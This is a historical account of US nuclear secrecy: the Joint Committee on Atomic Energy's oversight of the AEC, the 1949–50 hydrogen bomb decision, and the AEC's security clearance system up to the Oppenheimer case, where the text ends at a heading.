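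The 1958 amendment to the Atomic Energy Act came too late to cause Britain's decision to build a bomb, but it gave allies a new reason to build them. It allowed the United States to share weapon designs only with an ally that had already made substantial progress on atomic weapons by itself. Britain qualified because it had spent the previous eleven years developing its own, which the original law was supposed to discourage.

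## Congressional oversight of a secret programme, 1946–1977

Vandenberg and Hickenlooper learned of the Quebec Agreement in 1947 because they sat on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Most other members of Congress had no such access. That July, the Atomic Energy Commission (1947) told both chambers that a public report could not cover some important parts of its work, so it discussed those with the Joint Committee instead. The committee's eighteen members therefore had to do most of the checking that Congress, newspapers and voters share for an ordinary agency.

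Even fewer members of Congress had overseen the programme during the war. Shapin notes that Groves counted seven who officially knew of the bomb as the project neared success. The Army hid its funding requests in other agencies' budgets, and the chairmen of four committees passed them.

### How the committee worked

An American bill normally goes to separate committees in the House and the Senate. If the two chambers pass different versions, a temporary conference committee negotiates a compromise. For atomic energy, the Joint Committee did nearly all of this work itself. *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, a 2004 Congressional Research Service history of the committee, calls it the only permanent joint committee of modern times with the power to write legislation.

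The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had nine members from each chamber, of whom no more than five could belong to the same party. It received every bill that dealt mainly with atomic energy and sent identical versions to both chambers. If the chambers still disagreed, committee members also negotiated the final text. Only four of the Atomic Energy Commission's annual bills between 1958 and 1977 needed such negotiations. Few members left the committee, because they did not have to give up another committee seat to serve on it. The committee had about twenty staff when the law allowed most committees ten.

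The committee's strongest power was its right to information. Representative Clare Boothe Luce of Connecticut said in 1946 that many members disliked the AEC's "vast dictatorial domestic powers" but feared for the country's security without them. Congress responded by requiring the AEC to keep the committee "fully and currently informed." This duty was statutory, so the AEC could not ignore it as easily as it could have ignored a resolution.

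At first the committee had much less control over money. Most agencies need an authorisation, which permits a programme, before they can ask for an appropriation, which pays for it. The 1946 Act exempted the AEC from needing authorisations because its work was so secret. That left the House Appropriations Committee to examine the AEC's budget. Hewlett and Duncan report that in 1947 the AEC gave the responsible subcommittee unclassified figures and then classified ones, but the subcommittee's chairman found neither useful. The next year the AEC refused to rank its projects in order of priority.

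Congress enlarged the Joint Committee's powers in stages:

| Year | What the committee gained |
|---|---|
| 1951 | Thirty days' notice before the AEC exchanged Restricted Data with another country |
| 1954 | A duty on the Defense Department to keep it informed about atomic energy, and on all other agencies to answer its questions |
| 1954 | The power to classify its own documents, and authorisation of the AEC's new buildings and land |
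| 1957 | Authorisation of more of the AEC's programmes |
| 1963 | Authorisation of the AEC's entire budget |

Later laws added waiting periods for other decisions, including some on long-term electricity contracts. The delay gave the committee time to block a decision before it took effect. The committee seldom had to do so, because the AEC usually consulted it beforehand.

### Personnel files and a new chairman

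An early test of the committee's access came in March 1948 and involved Edward Condon, the physicist who had advised McMahon on the 1946 Act. The House Un-American Activities Committee, which hunted for Communists, called him one of the weakest links in atomic security and demanded the FBI's report on him. Truman responded by forbidding anyone in the executive branch outside his own office to release personnel records.

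Truman's order also shut the Joint Committee out of the AEC's personnel files. Hickenlooper, then the committee's chairman, telephoned Truman to ask for an exception, and Truman refused. But Lilienthal and the AEC's lawyer had worked out terms with the Attorney General that morning for letting the committee see the files, including FBI reports. The Attorney General explained the terms to Truman, who accepted them.

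Truman initially opposed restoring the committee's access, but the committee regained it within a month, largely thanks to the AEC, the agency it was supposed to oversee. The AEC had argued for an exception even before Truman issued the order, because it relied on the committee to defend it against the rest of Congress.

The committee was more forceful in the 1950s. Lewis Strauss, who became the AEC's chairman in 1953, also advised President Eisenhower and withheld some information, saying that his advice was confidential. Senator Clinton Anderson of New Mexico led the committee's opposition to him. Strauss turned down another term in 1958. The committee's senators agreed to confirm his successor, John McCone, only after he assured them that he shared their view of how to run the AEC. McCone then worked with the committee on its programmes even when they conflicted with the president's budget.

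### The stockpile numbers

The committee had much more trouble finding out how many bombs the United States had. Without that number, members could hardly tell whether the AEC needed another plant or whether the military could carry out its war plans.

In a speech in Detroit on 31 January 1949, McMahon, who had just become chairman again, asked, "Do we possess five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs?" He had served on the committee since its creation, but he did not know the answer or how fast the AEC was making new bombs. He said the United States had never before tried to keep such a large secret in peacetime. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes the speech.

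Two days later he asked whether releasing the number to the public would be worth studying. Other members wanted less openness. Senator Tom Connally complained that the AEC went "blah, blah all over the country about these bombs," and Senator Millard Tydings objected to a photograph of a model particle accelerator in the AEC's latest report. The AEC later showed that the report's photographs had already been published. On 9 February Truman ruled out any debate on the stockpile. Lilienthal told the Speaker of the House that the committee had failed as a way of keeping Congress informed.

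Publishing the number of bombs would have shown the Soviet Union how small the stockpile was, although the Soviets had already learned this from Fuchs. That risk was no reason to keep the number from the committee's own chairman. Even without an official figure, outsiders were making estimates. According to a New Zealand newspaper story, *"Hush-Hush" in U.S. on H-Bomb*, the *New Republic* used published data in March 1950 to estimate that the United States had 200 to 300 bombs.

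The AEC could also be slow to report bad news. In February 1949 staff at its Argonne laboratory near Chicago found that a bottle holding 289 grams of uranium was missing. The AEC was supposed to keep the committee "currently informed", but it told McMahon 79 days after the discovery. The committee questioned officials about it only after a newspaper reported the loss in May. Most of the uranium turned up.

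By 1951 the committee had asked the Defense Department for the numbers, types and locations of the weapons. George Marshall, the Secretary of Defense, refused because he thought disclosure would endanger the country while it was at war in Korea. The Los Angeles Review of Books describes a closed meeting that May at which thirteen members discussed asking again and one senator said, "They can't duck behind secrecy." The review says members had a legal right to the figures. Their claim was stronger against the AEC, which made the bombs, than against Marshall, whose department had no statutory duty to keep them informed until 1954.

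Marshall's worry about security had some basis, and the members shared it. At most one Capitol policeman guarded the vault where they kept their secrets, and they thought an intruder could easily overpower him. Their staff director proposed a detail of ten trained guards. The members liked the idea but balked at the $50,000 cost, and the meeting ended without a decision.

That summer the committee voted eleven to six to receive the stockpile information, according to a memorandum written the following March by the CIA's liaison with Congress (Pforzheimer, 1952). The six members who voted against it were refusing a fact that the committee needed for its work. Some of them may have feared being blamed for a leak. The committee kept even the vote secret from the rest of Congress.

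The same memorandum shows how far McMahon had moved since his Detroit speech. He again refused to let members see the evidence behind the CIA's estimates of the Soviet programme, and suggested that he, Hickenlooper and one senior House member might see it instead. Anderson and others replied that every member was entitled to all the information.

The Joint Committee eventually got the stockpile numbers, but other members of Congress could not. Stuart Symington had served on the Senate Armed Services Committee for eighteen years without learning how many atomic weapons the military had or where it kept them. The military also refused to tell his Foreign Relations subcommittee where it kept them overseas. He found out only after he joined the Joint Committee in 1971. He later chaired its subcommittee on military applications, and a congressional transcript from 1973–74 records an AEC general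 bringing him slides because the stockpile involved so many figures. The government first published the then-current size of the arsenal in May 2010.

### The document John Wheeler lost

In January 1953, the committee's staff lost part of the secret of the hydrogen bomb, which gave officials who wanted to tell the committee less their best argument. The United States had tested its first such device two months earlier, and no other country had one.

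*John Wheeler's H-bomb blues* (Wellerstein, 2019) reconstructs the episode from FBI files. William Borden, the committee's staff director, believed that Oppenheimer and others who advised the AEC had held back the hydrogen bomb, for which McMahon had campaigned. Borden and his assistants set out to prove it by writing a secret history of the programme, drawing on minutes, reports and even secret patent applications. By January they had a 91-page draft. The draft broke the rule of compartmentalization by putting the whole development of a successful design into one document. The staff noted proudly that, as far as they knew, nothing like it existed.

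The staff wanted John Wheeler, a physicist who led a hydrogen bomb project at Princeton, to check a six-page extract on a crucial stage of the work. The full history was top secret, so an armed guard would have had to carry it. The staff marked the extract only as secret so that they could send it by registered mail. Wheeler later told the FBI what a reader could learn from it, including that radiation could help compress the fuel and that a form of lithium was useful as fuel.

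On the night of 6 January, Wheeler took the extract on a sleeper train to Washington and read it in his berth. He thought he then put it back in a white envelope inside a larger brown one. In the morning he took the brown envelope into the toilet and left it wedged behind some pipes. He climbed onto a washstand and watched the next occupant through a grate until he could retrieve the envelope. When he looked inside shortly afterwards, the white envelope was gone.

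Borden called the FBI but chose not to tell the AEC, which heard from the FBI two days later. Agents had the railway carriage taken apart and interviewed the porter repeatedly, but never found the pages. They thought Wheeler had most likely failed to put the extract back and someone had thrown it out with the rubbish, but they could not rule out that a foreign agent had taken it. Wellerstein doubts that a spy took it, partly because a second secret document in the same envelope was still there. Also, Soviet intelligence agencies have boasted of their atomic successes since the Cold War but have never mentioned the extract.

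Eisenhower was furious and summoned the committee's leaders to the White House. McMahon, who died in 1952, and Carl Durham, the acting chairman after him, had apparently approved the history, but the other sixteen members seem not to have known it existed. At an emergency session, Millikin asked Borden, "What can I do, shoot you?" The committee dismissed Borden, who that November accused Oppenheimer of being a Soviet agent. Wheeler received only a reprimand because the AEC thought him too valuable to lose.

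The episode is weaker evidence against sharing secrets with Congress than it first appears. Wheeler ran a weapons project for the AEC and had a high-level clearance; he was not a congressman or an aide. He could have lost one of the AEC's own papers in the same way. The congressional staff were at fault for collecting so many secrets in one place and for sending the most sensitive pages by an easier route. They were also using their access to attack the AEC's advisers in private, and secrecy had hidden this from nearly all the elected members they worked for.

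### Watchdog and promoter

Critics complained more broadly that the committee promoted the industry and the weapons it was supposed to oversee. Its own account partly supports them. In a pamphlet, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1974) described a "watchdog" function, and then listed programmes it had "expedited and supported", including the hydrogen bomb, nuclear submarines, civilian nuclear power, food preserved by radiation and a new type of reactor that would make more plutonium than it used.

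The fullest study of the committee is by Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal, who published a report on it in 1961 and a book, *Government of the atom*, in 1963. The Congressional Research Service quotes the report at length. They thought the committee's essence was its "positive sense of mission." The committee was fairly passive in its first three years. From late 1949 it pressed a willing but cautious AEC to expand, and from 1955 it tried to speed up civilian nuclear power. It ignored the president's budget ceilings when they ruled out projects it wanted, and from 1957 it used its authorisation bills to start projects that the administration opposed.

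Secrecy made this much easier. On most subjects, members of Congress know enough to challenge a committee. Few knew much about atomic energy, and the committee held the information they would have needed to learn more. Green and Rosenthal found that when the committee's members largely agreed, Congress almost always followed them. The House and Senate usually saw one proposal rather than a choice of several, and the committee and the AEC settled many important questions in private.

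Some committee members were uneasy too. Craig Hosmer, a Republican, complained in 1960 that nobody clearly understood which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the AEC. In the 1970s, Symington was shocked by the influence that Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the nuclear submarine programme, had over the committee.

Defenders of the committee could point to its expertise and results. Green and Rosenthal called it probably the most powerful congressional committee in the country's history. They thought the United States would have spent substantially less on atomic energy and had considerably less advanced technology if ordinary committees had overseen the programme. Some of the committee's work was also awkward for the AEC, such as its hearings on radioactive fallout, and by the 1970s it held most of its hearings in public.

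In 2004, 27 years after the Joint Committee was abolished, the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 proposed it as a model for overseeing the intelligence agencies. Roll Call's *Panel That Folded in 1977 Is Suddenly Hot Again* (2004) reports that the commission thought the existing committees lacked "the power, influence and sustained capability" for the job. But those committees already had the same right to be "fully and currently informed," so that right alone cannot explain the Joint Committee's strength. The Joint Committee also had senior members, a large staff, and an agency that needed its protection.

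The defence and the criticism are largely compatible. The committee was good at making the AEC do more, but much less likely to ask whether the AEC was doing too much or whether its work was safe. Few people outside the committee knew enough to ask those questions themselves.

### The end of the AEC and the committee

That weakness became harder to defend once private companies began running reactors. The 1954 Act made the AEC responsible both for encouraging nuclear power and for licensing the plants and regulating their safety. An official who delayed a reactor over a safety problem was therefore slowing a programme the agency was meant to advance. The Joint Committee might have corrected this, but it had the same conflict, since it wanted more reactors and also supervised the regulator.

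By the early 1970s, groups worried about reactor safety were attacking the AEC's double role, and some of the committee's members had begun to share their concerns. The committee was also losing control of the agency. In 1973 Dixy Lee Ray, the AEC's new chairman, reorganised the agency's staff without seeking the committee's approval, as her predecessors would have done. The members disagreed about how to respond, and the reorganisation stood.

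In the autumn of 1974 President Gerald Ford signed a law that abolished the AEC. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety of civilian plants, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over research and weapons. That October the House gave another committee the job of reviewing civilian nuclear energy. In 1976 Common Cause, a public advocacy group, called the Joint Committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry."

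House Democrats stripped the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of its power in January 1977. According to press reports at the time, liberals wanted to slow the development of nuclear energy and pay more attention to public health, waste and the spread of nuclear weapons. Both chambers voted in August to abolish the committee, and the law (U.S. Congress, 1977) took effect when the president approved it on 20 September. The duty to keep Congress "fully and currently informed" remains in the U.S. Code's *Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* subchapter, but agencies now owe it to each chamber's ordinary committees.

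## The hydrogen bomb decision, 1949–1950

The Joint Committee pressed hard for a new weapon in the autumn of 1949. On 23 September Truman announced that the Soviet Union had set off an atomic explosion. On 31 January 1950 he announced that the AEC would work on a hydrogen bomb, which might be a thousand times more powerful than the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. Between the two announcements, a small group of officials and scientists argued over the decision, almost entirely in secret.

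### Why nobody knew whether it would work

An atomic bomb splits heavy nuclei, while a hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusion, the joining of light ones. Bethe (1950) explained the difference in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. An uncharged neutron can enter a uranium nucleus at any speed, so temperature hardly affects a fission chain reaction. Hydrogen nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide very fast, which requires enormous heat. The Sun is so large that radiation takes about 10,000 years to escape from its centre. On Earth the heat would escape almost at once, so the fuel would have to react within millionths of a second.

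The design scientists had in mind in 1949, called the Super, would use an atomic bomb to ignite deuterium, the hydrogen in heavy water. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989), a history of the scientists' part in the decision, reports that physicists at Los Alamos had worried since 1944 that deuterium would lose heat too quickly to ignite. Adding tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen, would lower the temperature needed. But tritium had to be made in reactors, using neutrons that could otherwise have made plutonium. No small experiment could settle whether a design worked, so someone would have to build and explode one.

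If the deuterium ignited, the explosion could be almost any size, because deuterium was cheap and designers could keep adding more. Bethe worked out the effects of a bomb a thousand times as powerful as the one at Hiroshima. The radius of severe blast damage grows with the cube root of the energy, so it would increase tenfold, from one mile to ten, and the damaged area would increase a hundredfold. The flash could cause fatal burns 20 miles away or more.

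### The campaign for the Super

Before the Soviet test, the Super was a minor project. Edward Teller, a Hungarian-born physicist and its most persistent advocate, later counted only three senior physicists, including himself, who had worked on it between 1947 and 1949. Together they had spent about eleven months on it. Truman seems not to have known about the work. The *Bulletin* often criticised secrecy, but its editors had chosen not to publish speculation about a hydrogen bomb, in case it encouraged the Soviets to build one.

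Lewis Strauss, then one of the five AEC commissioners, proposed on 5 October an effort comparable to the one that had produced the first atomic bomb. He made sure his memorandum reached McMahon and the White House. Lawrence and Luis Alvarez, another Berkeley physicist, went to Los Alamos to consult Teller and then to Washington, where they told McMahon that for the first time they were afraid America might lose a war. They argued that the Soviet Union would struggle to match American production of atomic bombs and so had every reason to try for the Super first, but they had no direct evidence of a Soviet programme. Alvarez recalled that when they called on Lilienthal, Lilienthal turned his chair around and looked out of the window.

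Secrecy kept information even from officials who were supposed to give advice. Kennan, the State Department's head of policy planning, never knew how many atomic bombs the United States had or how powerful the newer ones were, so he had no good way to judge how much the Super would add. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, described this problem in The New York Review of Books in 1982.

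### The advisory committee's report

The AEC took the question to its General Advisory Committee, nine outside scientists and engineers chaired by Oppenheimer. Eight of them met in Washington on the last weekend of October. The ninth, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe and had written to Oppenheimer that he deplored the prospect of a great effort on the Super but could not conclude that the country should forgo it.

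The General Advisory Committee (1949) unanimously opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, even though its members thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing one within five years. They doubted that it would destroy more area per dollar than atomic bombs, and objected that it could not be used only against military targets. They still wanted the AEC to study ways of making more fissionable material and to work harder on atomic weapons for the battlefield.

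The members disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted an unconditional commitment never to produce the Super. They wrote that it "might become a weapon of genocide" and that American restraint could set an example that put some limit on war. They also argued that if the Soviets built and used one, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs as with a Super.

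Fermi and Rabi used even harsher language, calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light," but they proposed a more flexible policy. The president would declare the Super wrong and invite other countries to pledge not to develop it. The pledge would not need inspectors, because a country would have to test the weapon and other countries could probably detect the explosion from abroad. American aircraft had just detected the Soviet atomic test this way. Fermi testified at Oppenheimer's 1954 security hearing that he had wanted to "outlaw the thing before it was born" (*In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, ed. Polenberg, 2002).

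Both positions had gaps. The majority gave little reason to think that Stalin would follow an American example. Fermi and Rabi implied that the United States would need the Super if the Soviets went ahead, but they also wrote that atomic bombs were enough for retaliation. Galison and Bernstein add that the committee never explained why it now opposed the weapon after supporting slow research on it since 1947. Oppenheimer had written on 21 October that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon." Conant seems to have done the most to change Oppenheimer's mind. Oppenheimer's opponents later used the committee's advice against him.

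Lee DuBridge, the president of Caltech and one of the six, quantified the military argument in December. He estimated that each Super would use the fissionable material of four atomic bombs, plus tritium from reactors that could instead have made material for four more. Each Super would therefore displace about eight atomic bombs and do as much damage as about thirty. After allowing for other costs, he thought the Super would cost a half to a third as much for each square mile destroyed. That saving was much smaller than the thousandfold increase in energy suggested.

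### The AEC splits and the advocates answer

The five commissioners could not agree either. Lilienthal (1949) sent their views to Truman on 9 November in *Development of a "Super" Bomb*. He, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth opposed developing the weapon at that time. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach the Soviet government in secret about controlling weapons of mass destruction, then build the Super if that failed and the Defense Department agreed. All five agreed that public discussion was unavoidable and desirable, and that the general principles were so well known that discussing them would reveal no secrets.

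With Borden's help, McMahon now made the advocates' case directly to Truman in a 5,000-word brief that attacked the moral distinction between atomic and hydrogen bombs. If one Super could burn 1,000 square miles and 143 atomic bombs could do the same, he asked, why was only the Super immoral? The comparison was awkward for anyone who accepted atomic bombs, as most of the advisory committee did. DuBridge replied that a country whose moral position was already bad should try to improve it, not make it worse.

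In *The United States Military Position* (1949), dated 23 November, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the hydrogen bomb if the United States did not, and that American restraint would not stop others from developing it. They thought these considerations outweighed any moral objection. They also wanted the decision kept secret. They were less sure what the weapon was for. Their chairman, Omar Bradley, had told the advisory committee in October that its main value was psychological, and in November the head of the Military Liaison Committee admitted that analysts had not thought deeply about how to use it.

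In his *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss (1949) argued that a "government of atheists" would not give up a weapon on moral grounds, and that the Soviets might already be well advanced. He also corrected a warning by the commissioners that perhaps ten Supers could dangerously pollute the atmosphere, since later studies put the number at many hundreds. The letter did not mention approaching Moscow first, an idea he had supported sixteen days earlier.

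### Seven minutes at the White House

On 19 November Truman asked Lilienthal, Louis Johnson and Acheson, now Secretary of State, to advise him on the hydrogen bomb. Johnson wanted to build it and Lilienthal did not, so the recommendation depended on Acheson. After a stormy first meeting on 22 December, Acheson negotiated with the other two separately. He had already listened to Oppenheimer and could not see how to persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example.

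Truman did not wait for them. Johnson sent him a second paper from the Joint Chiefs in January, and by the 19th Truman had told Acheson that the paper made good sense. Newspapers had begun to report the dispute, and McMahon passed on a warning that a committee member might raise it on the floor of Congress. Two of the three commissioners who had opposed the Super were wavering.

The three advisers met for the second and last time on 31 January, agreed to recommend going ahead, and took their two-page report to Truman. Lilienthal began to explain his misgivings, but Truman cut him short. "Can the Russians do it?" he asked. When they all nodded, he said there was no choice. The meeting lasted seven minutes. This account comes from Acheson's assistant, who probably heard it from Acheson soon afterwards.

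In *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) told the public only that the AEC would "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons," including the hydrogen bomb. Lilienthal had suggested the word "continue" to show that the work was not new.

### Deciding without choosing

The subtitle of Schilling's *The H-Bomb Decision* (1961) describes the outcome as "How to decide without actually choosing." Truman's three advisers on the question disagreed about whether the country should have the hydrogen bomb and what it would be for. Truman ordered only the step that all three could accept, which was to find out whether the weapon was possible, and left the larger questions for later.

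The drafting of the recommendation supports this reading. Acheson had wanted to say explicitly that Truman was reserving the decision on production, but he dropped the passage when Johnson objected. To satisfy Lilienthal, he added a review of military and foreign policy. That review produced the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, which quotes the advisers' worry that a programme to test feasibility might prejudge "the more fundamental decisions."

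Their worry was justified. The advisory committee had pointed out that the only way to find out whether the Super worked was to build and explode one, so a feasibility programme was very close to a programme to build the bomb. Truman soon settled the larger questions too. On 10 March, before the review was finished and before anyone knew how to make the weapon, he secretly ordered preparations to produce it. By then the Fuchs case had made officials more afraid of a Soviet lead, but Truman had learned of Fuchs's spying only on 1 February, so it cannot explain the January decision.

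### The gag and the burned magazines

In November 1949, after a senator mentioned the Super on television and the *Washington Post* picked up the story, Truman forbade officials and scientific advisers to discuss it. On the day of his decision, Truman (1950) wrote to Lilienthal that nobody was to release further official information without his approval. Lilienthal told the advisory committee at a meeting he compared to a funeral party. In March the AEC barred its employees and consultants from discussing even unclassified technical aspects of the weapon. Physics Today's *H-Bomb Talk Restricted* (1950) reported that the AEC later withdrew the wording of this order but apparently not the order itself.

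Bethe was one of the people the AEC most wanted to keep quiet. Teller had asked him to join the project, but he refused after talking with Weisskopf about what the world would be like after a war fought with hydrogen bombs. He then wrote an article for the April issue of *Scientific American*, explaining the physics and asking the country to reconsider. The AEC saw a copy of a draft he had sent to colleagues. Alfred McCoy writes in *Scientific American* (2020) that the AEC telegraphed the magazine to stop publication after part of the issue had been printed.

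Gerard Piel, the publisher, asked what the AEC objected to. Officials answered that giving any details could endanger security, but eventually agreed to let the article run with deletions. These came to four technical paragraphs, according to MuckRock's *Read the Scientific American article the government deemed too dangerous to publish*, which draws on the FBI's file. About 3,000 copies of the original version had already been printed. By Piel's account, one of his colleagues suggested burning them, and the AEC's security officers agreed. Piel feared that someone would leak the affair to congressional investigators and ruin the magazine, so he called the *New York Times*, which put the story on its front page on 1 April.

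According to The Press' *HYDROGEN BOMB* (1950), the magazine's editors told reporters that they had not thought any of the deleted material was secret. The AEC could argue that a foreign reader would learn more from facts selected by Bethe, who had led theoretical work at Los Alamos, than from the same facts in a newspaper. But by deleting material, the AEC signaled to foreign readers that something in the article mattered, which its usual "no comment" was meant to avoid. The censors cut some of the physics but left in Bethe's moral argument against the bomb.

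Secrecy also made it harder to build the weapon. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, needed theoretical physicists, and many of the best would not come. He cabled the AEC in March that the most useful step would be to tell scientists the real state of the work, which would probably reveal little to Stalin that he did not already know or suspect.

### Would a public debate have changed the outcome?

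Several of the Super's opponents thought an open discussion might have led to the opposite decision. Robert Bacher, a former AEC commissioner, implied as much, and Conant and the rest of the advisory committee agreed. But not all of the opponents had wanted a debate beforehand. Bethe feared in 1949 that a public controversy would push the Soviets into a race, and Szilard thought the public was not yet ready to judge the question.

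The polls only partly support them. In a Gallup survey taken between 28 January and 2 February, 73 percent favoured trying to build the bomb and 18 percent were against. But 45 percent wanted to seek an agreement with the Soviet Union first, while 48 percent wanted to go ahead without one. In March, 68 percent favoured seeking international control before proceeding and 23 percent did not, although more than three-fifths expected the attempt to fail. A longer debate would probably not have persuaded a majority to give up the weapon, but it might have persuaded a majority to support negotiating first, since opinion moved that way within weeks once people could discuss the question.

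A debate in 1949 would also have had to overcome fear of the Soviet Union. Bundy found no sign that Soviet leaders hesitated over their own hydrogen bomb, and their first thermonuclear test came less than a year after the American one of November 1952. This makes the majority's hope of leading by example look weak, but it does not show that the United States had to hurry. Herbert York, a physicist who later directed a weapons laboratory, compared the two countries' tests and concluded that even if the United States had done nothing until the first Soviet thermonuclear test, it would have had time to catch up, protected meanwhile by its far larger stock of atomic bombs. Truman could not have known this in January 1950. Bundy accepts York's technical case but thinks that no president could have survived the political damage of an apparent Soviet lead.

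Bundy therefore thinks the real missed opportunity was the proposal by Fermi and Rabi, which he describes as an early version of a test ban. Each government would have promised not to explode a thermonuclear device but could have continued theoretical work. Each could have checked on the other without sending inspectors, whom Stalin would never have accepted. The United States and the Soviet Union did ban atmospheric tests without inspection in 1963, but by then both had hydrogen bombs, whereas a ban in 1950 might have prevented the weapon from existing.

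Bundy overstates the case when he writes that nobody presented Truman with any such alternative. In their memorandum of 9 November, the commissioners told him that two advisers favoured a conditional pledge and attached the advisory committee's report. The memorandum also recorded that all five commissioners agreed the United States could probably detect a first Soviet test. Truman had the elements of a test ban in his papers for almost three months, but nobody put them together and argued for them. Fermi and Rabi kept to the secrecy rules and did not lobby, nobody asked them to elaborate, and the officials working for the three advisers never studied the idea.

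Openness would probably have helped most here. Journalists, legislators and physicists outside the government could have asked why the only choices were racing and abstaining, and Truman might have had to answer. Stalin could still have refused an agreement, or signed one and prepared a test in secret. But a refusal would have done the United States little harm, since its scientists did not yet know how to build the bomb and could have kept working on the theory while the diplomats talked.

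Vannevar Bush made a last attempt in 1952, urging Acheson to seek an agreement before the first American thermonuclear test. He too obeyed the secrecy rules and argued only in private. Acheson would not try to stop a programme that by then had a promising design and strong political support, and nobody took Bush's argument to Truman.

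## Security clearances and the treatment of scientists, 1947–1954

The physicists who debated the hydrogen bomb could do so only because the AEC had cleared them to see its secrets, and the AEC could revoke that clearance. In 1954 it revoked the clearance of Oppenheimer, the best known of them. His case was an extreme use of a routine procedure that applied to every scientist, engineer and typist who needed access to Restricted Data.

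Security clearances predated the AEC; Quist notes that key staff of the wartime NDRC already needed one from the Army or the Navy. The 1946 Act made clearance a permanent legal requirement, which applied to many people outside the government. According to the Atomic Energy Commission (1955), companies and universities under contract employed about 136,000 of the 142,000 people in its programme in September 1954.

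### How the AEC judged a person

The AEC used the FBI's report on a person's character, associations and loyalty to decide whether giving that person access would endanger the country. A loyal person who drank too much or talked too freely could still be a "security risk" (Wulf 1976, *An Administrative History of Personnel Security Programs in the Atomic Energy Commission*).

In November 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission (1951) adopted two lists of warning signs. Those on the first list created a presumption of risk, and included spying, membership in an organisation that the Attorney General had declared subversive, lying on a security questionnaire and serious disregard for security rules. Officials had to weigh the items on the second list case by case. These included "sympathetic association" with Communists, conscientious objection to military service that was not clearly religious,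 and homosexuality. Most of the political items applied to a person's spouse as well, and officials could also count unlisted facts against someone. They were also supposed to consider what the programme would lose without the person, as they did with John Wheeler.

If an FBI report raised doubts about someone, the person received a letter setting out the allegations in as much detail as security allowed, and had ten days to answer and ask for a hearing. The local AEC manager then appointed a board of three, including someone familiar with the person's field if possible. The person could bring a lawyer, call witnesses and challenge a board member for bias. The board could accept hearsay and consider a refusal to testify. It had to recommend denial unless it found that clearance would be safe.

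The board could read the FBI's reports, but the accused and their lawyer could not. If an informant wanted to stay anonymous, the accused might not be able to question them. The FBI had good reason to protect its sources, who might otherwise have stopped talking, but secrecy made it very hard to expose an informant's mistake or grudge. In 1959 the Supreme Court ruled for an engineer who had lost a Defense Department clearance without being able to confront the people who informed on him. Wulf reports that the AEC then became the first agency to let people confront their accusers, with very limited exceptions.

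The board's decision was only advisory. The local manager reviewed the record, found out how a denial would affect the programme, and sent a recommendation to the AEC's general manager in Washington. If the recommendation was unfavourable, the person could appeal to a Personnel Security Review Board, which was also advisory. The general manager made the final decision. Until September 1950 only people already in the programme could appeal, so a rejected applicant had no recourse.

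### How many people lost their clearance

The AEC had about 200,000 people investigated between January 1947 and the end of 1950, including all the staff it inherited from the Manhattan Project. It examined about 2,300 of them more closely. The table compares those cases with the formal hearings at one AEC regional office and with Wulf's figures for Truman's 1947 loyalty programme for federal employees.

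| Cases | Total | Cleared | Refused or removed | Other outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEC cases needing further review, 1947–1950 | About 2,300 | About 700 | No separate figure | About 1,600 people either left before a decision or failed to get clearance |
| Formal hearings at one AEC regional office, about 1950–1953 | 56 | 28 | 18 | 8 pending, 2 cancelled |
| Federal loyalty boards, 1947–1953 | 26,236 | 18,279, including some unfinished cases | 560 | 6,828 applicants withdrew; the Army handled 569 |

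The AEC's figure of 1,600, or 0.8 percent of everyone investigated, is an upper limit on denials. Some of the 1,600 probably left for ordinary reasons, and others may have resigned to avoid a hearing. The regional office had about 700 doubtful cases in three years, of which only 56 reached a formal hearing. People whose hearings led to a decision won more often than they lost, though those with strong cases may have been more willing to fight.

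Security investigations also cost the AEC $12.6 million in the 1954 fiscal year, about half of what it spent on biology and medicine. That November it introduced a cheaper "L" clearance for people who needed access only to the least sensitive secrets.

### Edward Condon and the student fellowships

Being cleared did not protect a scientist from further accusations, as Edward Condon's case shows. Condon was director of the National Bureau of Standards, a government laboratory. In March 1948, the House Un-American Activities Committee called him a weak link, only days after the Commerce Department's loyalty board had cleared him. The committee quoted a letter from FBI director J. Edgar Hoover about Condon's contacts with a suspected Soviet spy, but left out Hoover's statement that there was no evidence linking those contacts to espionage.

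The AEC cleared Condon that July. He asked the House committee for a hearing but did not get one until 1952. By then he had left the government to direct research at Corning Glass Works, where he needed a new clearance for the company's military work. The Navy granted it in 1954, then suspended it that October after the decision became public. Condon gave up and resigned from Corning. Repeated investigations had not found him disloyal, but he lost a job because any agency could reopen the question.

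A dispute in 1949 extended the checks to students who would see no secrets. The AEC funded science fellowships, and the National Research Council selected the fellows. Fellows doing unclassified work did not need a clearance. In May the public learned that one of them, Hans Freistadt, who was studying general relativity at the University of North Carolina, was a Communist. Freistadt confirmed this to the Joint Committee.

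Critics objected to spending public money on training a Communist whom the AEC could probably never employ. Lilienthal, Oppenheimer and other scientific leaders replied that the FBI should not investigate students whose work was open to everyone. They feared that students would have to conform politically to get a scientific education. The critics had a reasonable point about how to spend a limited training budget, but investigating these students could not protect secrets, because the students had no access to any.

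The AEC tried to satisfy Congress by requiring fellows to take a loyalty oath and state that they were not Communists. In August Congress went further and required an FBI investigation of every fellow. The rule excluded Communists but also reduced support for open research, because the National Research Council refused to run the unclassified programme on those terms and the AEC cut it back sharply.

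### The charges against Oppenheimer

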